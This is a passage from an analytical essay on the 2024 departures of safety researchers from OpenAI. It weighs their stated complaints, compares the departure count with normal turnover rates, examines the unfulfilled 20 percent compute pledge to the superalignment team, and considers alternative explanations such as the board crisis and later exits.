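| Person | Trust in leadership | Preparation for AGI | Security | Resources | Freedom to publish | Accountability | None given |
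|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Jan Leike | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Gretchen Krueger | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Ilya Sutskever | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Cullen O'Keefe | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
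| Pavel Izmailov | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Ryan Lowe | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

No complaint comes up more than three times. Aschenbrenner's two complaints weren't reasons for leaving, since OpenAI dismissed him. Krueger also said she shared Leike's concerns, which would add three more complaints to hers, but she didn't name them herself.

Saunders, Leike and Aschenbrenner, who had all worked on superalignment, complained about security and a shortage of resources. Each could see the shortage for himself, so their agreement is good evidence that it existed, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the company. Nobody outside the team gave a lack of computing power as a reason for leaving, perhaps because governance researchers need very little of it.

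Only Saunders and Kokotajlo said they had lost trust in the leadership. Business Insider wrote on 23 May that both men had quit for "similar reasons", but Saunders had not yet given any. Although he later agreed with Kokotajlo, readers in May had evidence only of Kokotajlo's reasons.

Only Kokotajlo objected to how OpenAI controlled what its researchers published, and only Krueger mentioned inequality and the environment.

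Sutskever's row probably understates his distrust of Altman. In 2023, before he voted to dismiss Sam Altman, he compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Greg Brockman shouldn't run OpenAI, according to Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, which discusses the *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026. Tech Brew reported that one of his memos began with a list headed "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of . . .", and that the first item was "Lying". In his farewell message, six months after the vote, he said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI under Altman. He may have changed his mind or just been polite, so the message is poor evidence that he trusted Altman. Distrust was evidently not limited to the people who admitted it publicly.

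Distrust of Altman also predated the exits. The investigation drew on notes in which Dario Amodei, who left in 2020 and went on to run Anthropic, wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the two men's material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The reporters found no single piece of conclusive evidence in it. Each incident might look minor by itself, which could explain why people who said they had lost trust struggled to point to a decisive event.

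One former employee later wrote that untrustworthy leadership was a significant factor in their leaving OpenAI, but that bad safety policies were not, because it is really hard to know which policies to adopt. These are separate complaints, though outsiders tend to merge them. Someone could accept every safety rule OpenAI had written and still resign because they didn't believe its leaders would follow them.

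### Comparing the losses with normal turnover

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI were left. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman named eight people who had gone: Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, John Schulman, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Burns was the lead author of the superalignment team's paper on weak-to-strong generalization. The Decoder reported that Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, had taken over the team's work from Leike. Markov and Wu later joined the court brief against OpenAI's restructuring. Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo himself bring the number of named departures to 13, so a loss of about 14 is believable.

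The count still comes from one former employee, Kokotajlo, who had left four months earlier and must have learned of the later exits from friends or public announcements. He also decided who counted as working on AGI safety, and the article didn't list the original 30 or make clear whether the remaining 16 included replacements. He told Goldman that he couldn't speak to the reasons behind all the resignations, and he only suspected that the others shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it.

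The number of departures means little without a normal turnover rate to compare it with. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) estimated that 67 percent of OpenAI's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 64 percent at Meta, 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 80 percent at Anthropic. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the calculation used people hired between 2021 and early 2023.

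If people leave at a steady rate, the share who stay for eight months is 0.67 raised to the power 8/24, or about 0.875. The expected loss from a group of 30 is then:

30 × (1 − 0.875) ≈ 4

Kokotajlo's figures imply a loss of 14, more than three times as many. If the group had kept shrinking at that pace, about 15 percent of it would have remained after two years, compared with SignalFire's figure of 67 percent for the company.

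The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Safety staff normally leave at the same rate as everyone else at OpenAI.
- People are as likely to leave in their fourth year as in their first two, which are the only years SignalFire measured.
- Kokotajlo's count covers the eight months from January to August 2024. He spoke of an exodus "in 2024" but gave no starting date.
- LinkedIn profiles are accurate enough. SignalFire used what people had written about themselves and warned that the dates may be wrong or incomplete.

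None of these is likely to explain the whole gap. Even over a full year, the expected loss would be only five or six people. If Kokotajlo's definition was too narrow and the real group had 60 members, seven or eight would leave through normal turnover, about half the number he counted.

If 30 people each decided independently whether to leave, and left at the normal rate, the chance of losing 14 or more in eight months would be roughly 1 in 200,000, so coincidence is very unlikely. But colleagues don't decide independently. When both heads of a team resign and the company breaks the team up, everyone on it has a reason to reconsider at the same time. The departures could therefore reflect either lost trust in Altman or a badly handled reorganisation, and the numbers alone can't show which.

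The spring departures are weaker evidence on their own. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, put the superalignment team at about 25 people when OpenAI dissolved it. Four members, not counting Izmailov, had left between mid-February and mid-May. Normal turnover would produce about one departure in that time, and the chance of four or more would be about 3 percent. Even that figure makes the cluster look more unusual than it was, because the start and end dates were chosen after the fact to coincide with resignations.

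#### The base-rate objection

A reader of one list of departures complained in May 2024 that such lists gave only absolute numbers. The blogger who made the list had asked three chatbots to name the ten people, past or present, who mattered most to AGI safety at OpenAI, and found that over 70 percent of those named had left. The reader asked one of the chatbots the same question about people who had advanced AGI capabilities, and found that about 60 percent of them had left.

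The reader was right to ask for a comparison group, but this one supports few conclusions. With ten names on a list, the difference between 60 and 70 percent is one person. The chatbots' safety lists also included people like Amodei, who had left years earlier, so they covered departures from OpenAI's whole history, not just those in 2024.

The forum user's comparison of signatories to the November 2023 staff letter is a better check. The user found that 56 of about 770 employees had left by late September 2024, or about 7 percent in ten months. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about two people. The user counted only departures they could verify, so the true rate was probably higher and closer to SignalFire's. The departure rate for OpenAI's other researchers over the same months is still missing. If a third of them had also left, the losses among safety staff would look much less unusual.

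### The promise of computing power

Reporters have been best able to test the complaint about a shortage of computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but Kahn's sources said the team received a much smaller share of the regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" computing power for new projects between budget meetings, but managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

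Sources disagreed about when the shortage started. Five told Kahn that it grew worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while another said it had been there from the beginning, in July 2023. If it did begin in July, it can't have been a punishment for Sutskever's vote against Altman in November.

According to passages that Zvi quotes from a 2026 *New Yorker* article, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

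The 1 or 2 percent and the promised 20 percent don't measure the same thing, so they don't show that OpenAI delivered less than a tenth of what it had promised. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team whether the pledge meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, meant to give the team 5 of them a year, and had since doubled its total to 200, those 5 units would be 2.5 percent of the total. A team getting 1 or 2 percent would then have been receiving 40 to 80 percent of what it was due.

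In her reported answer, Murati didn't tell Leike to wait for the later years of the pledge, which makes the generous reading harder to believe. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to the promised amount. Because OpenAI broke up the team after ten months, it never had to show how much it would have delivered by the end of the fourth year.

Together, the two reports confirm what Leike, Saunders and Aschenbrenner said about resources. Some of the same people may have spoken to both publications, but the second report added a number and a named executive's reply. The reports also lend some support to the wider complaint about trust, because the company had made the promise publicly and benefited from it. Leike told *The New Yorker* that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

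The reports have no bearing on Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing or Krueger's about documentation and policy enforcement. They also don't prove that the shortage caused anyone to resign. One source said the shortage existed from the start. If that is right, people put up with it for months before they resigned.

### Other explanations

The board crisis is the most plausible alternative explanation to a gradual loss of trust, though the two are hard to separate. Sutskever never returned to work after OpenAI reinstated Altman, and Kahn's sources said he had no access to the superalignment team's research from then on. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. In practice, he left in November 2023, though his departure wasn't announced until May. According to Bloomberg, his departure was the last straw for Leike, so the two exits shouldn't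 count as separate reactions to the same problem.

Commenters under *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* wondered if Sutskever had a six-month notice period, since his announcement came almost exactly six months after the crisis. Others thought he or the company had delayed the announcement until after the launch of GPT-4o, which took place the day before. Nobody there had evidence for either theory. If either is right, the notice period or the launch partly explains why the departures clustered in May.

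Another commenter on that post described OpenAI as competing factions that gave different weight to scaling, products and safety. On this view, the superalignment team was the safety faction's sincere project, which Altman's side wanted or tolerated for its own reasons, and the team lost its protection when the safety faction lost the board fight. That fits the accounts of the five sources who said the shortage became worse after November, but it fits Kokotajlo's case less well, because he had started thinking about leaving before the crisis. The crisis probably sped up a process that was already under way.

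The crisis and its aftermath may also have made OpenAI a harder place to work for everyone. Murati, McGrew and Barret Zoph, another research vice president, all left within a few days in September 2024. Transformer cited a report in The Information that blamed burnout and "turf wars" between executives and described Altman as avoiding difficult decisions. Two of the three had been involved in refusing superalignment's requests for computing power, so neglect of safety can't be the whole explanation for departures from the company that year.

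Better offers from competitors explain some exits. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. The firm attributed this to Anthropic's culture, the autonomy it gave researchers and the popularity of its Claude models among developers, and didn't mention safety. Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic. But former OpenAI staff who worried about safety had founded Anthropic, so a move there may reflect both a better offer and a judgement about safety. Money is an especially poor explanation for Kokotajlo, who expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing the exit agreement.

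Sutskever said he was leaving for a personal project, and he later founded a company. Fortune wrote that he and Schulman had both left to focus more on safe AI. If so, leaving for the project is consistent with leaving over safety. He may have thought OpenAI was doing safety badly, or just wanted to do it his own way, with his own staff and budget.

#### Disagreement about research

OpenAI's leaders may have thought that superalignment was the wrong kind of research. In their May reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward" and called for rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones.

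A company can reasonably choose between those approaches, and a researcher whose approach isn't chosen can leave without bad faith on either side. But the description doesn't fit the superalignment team very well. The team ran experiments on real models, and Saunders's group built a tool for debugging them. Leike's list of neglected topics also included security and monitoring, which have nothing to do with a preference for theory.

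Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who expected AGI to take decades, objected to the focus on its dangers. They thought AI could help with what they considered the real threats to humanity, such as climate change and pandemics. If OpenAI's leaders had agreed, they would have had an honest reason to give superalignment fewer resources. But they had publicly promised to solve the problem within four years, which makes little sense if they expected AGI in the 2050s. Goldman also notes that researchers working on AGI safety developed some of the best methods for keeping current models from writing malware or helping people make biological weapons. The work was therefore useful even if AGI was far off.

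LeCun's argument is about whether the people who left were right, not why they left. Someone can resign over a danger that turns out to be distant. At most, his view explains why colleagues who saw the same things at OpenAI stayed, since they may have thought there was plenty of time.

### Whether safety work continued elsewhere

OpenAI's general answer was that it had spread safety work through the company rather than given it up. It reassigned the remaining members of the superalignment team, and Kokotajlo accepted that some of them could continue similar projects. In late May 2024 it set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations about critical safety decisions on all its projects. In August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board.

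A good argument for this arrangement is that others can ignore a separate safety team, while a safety researcher who sits with the people training a model can influence it every day. The committee was a less convincing answer at first. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman would lead it himself, so the person whose decisions had provoked the complaints would help oversee those decisions. Kolter's later appointment as chair partly solved this problem.

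Kahn's sources said the team lacked computing power and someone senior enough to fight for it. Researchers reassigned to product teams might still have neither.

The teams that took on long-term questions afterwards didn't last either. Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team ended when he left in October 2024. He wrote that its economists would move under OpenAI's chief economist, other members would join various teams, and some projects would go to Joshua Achiam's new mission alignment team. According to Platformer, OpenAI later disbanded that team too and made Achiam its "chief futurist". A project could therefore have changed hands twice in less than two years without OpenAI cancelling it.

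OpenAI could have answered most of the doubts by publishing how many people worked on controlling future systems and how much computing power they used, before and after May 2024, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Tech Brew reported that when *The New Yorker* asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One reply is weak evidence, since the representative may not have recognised the term. But Altman was not much firmer when he told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

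### The later exits of 2024

If a lasting problem at OpenAI caused the spring exits, people who left later in the year should have described something similar. Their accounts partly support this explanation.

Schulman left in August, about three months after taking over from Leike. In the post announcing his move to Anthropic, he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he wasn't leaving because OpenAI failed to support alignment research. That directly contradicts Leike and counts against Kokotajlo's belief that most of the people who left shared his worries. Schulman had reasons to be tactful about a company he had co-founded. Still, nobody has published evidence that he privately thought otherwise, though he could have focused on alignment by staying in charge of it at OpenAI.

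Brundage gave several reasons in October and couldn't say which mattered most. He wanted more time for research he had no room for at OpenAI, he wanted people to see him as impartial, and he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. He also wanted more freedom to publish, because OpenAI had become so prominent, and people reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important.

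Brundage's account is the best support for Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing, because Brundage led the company's policy research and had helped write its publishing rules. But he thought some limits were reasonable and said they had become too much for him. Unlike Kokotajlo, he didn't blame OpenAI's lobbyists. His account confirms that the limits were tight enough to help push a senior researcher out, but not that the company was hiding research on AI's risks.

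Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He treated being on course to be ready in time as a separate question, which he left open. Kokotajlo's answer to that question had been no. Although the two men largely agreed about the state of the company in 2024, Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence in it, while Brundage recommended it as a place to work.

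Rosie Campbell, who later told the jury in Musk's lawsuit how her team had ended, left a few weeks after Brundage. In her farewell message, she praised OpenAI for supporting "slightly weird" policy research on topics like dangerous capabilities and digital sentience, but said she was leaving partly because Brundage had left. Changes over the previous year and "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture" had also unsettled her.

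Campbell left partly because of the earlier exits, and the same effect could account for some of the 14 departures Kokotajlo counted. Suppose three people on a team of ten resign because they distrust the leadership. Two more may then leave because their manager has gone, and another because there is nobody left to work with. Six people would have left, but only three of them over a complaint about the leadership. This explanation does not apply to Krueger, who decided to leave before she heard about Sutskever's and Leike's departures, or to Kokotajlo, who resigned a month before them.

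Steven Adler left in November 2024 after about four years of safety work at the company. In January 2025 he wrote on X that the pace of AI development terrified him and that no AI lab had a solution to alignment. He worried that, in a race, a careful developer could fall behind a careless one. He agreed with Kokotajlo about the danger but put much of the blame on competition between companies, which would still exist if OpenAI replaced Altman.
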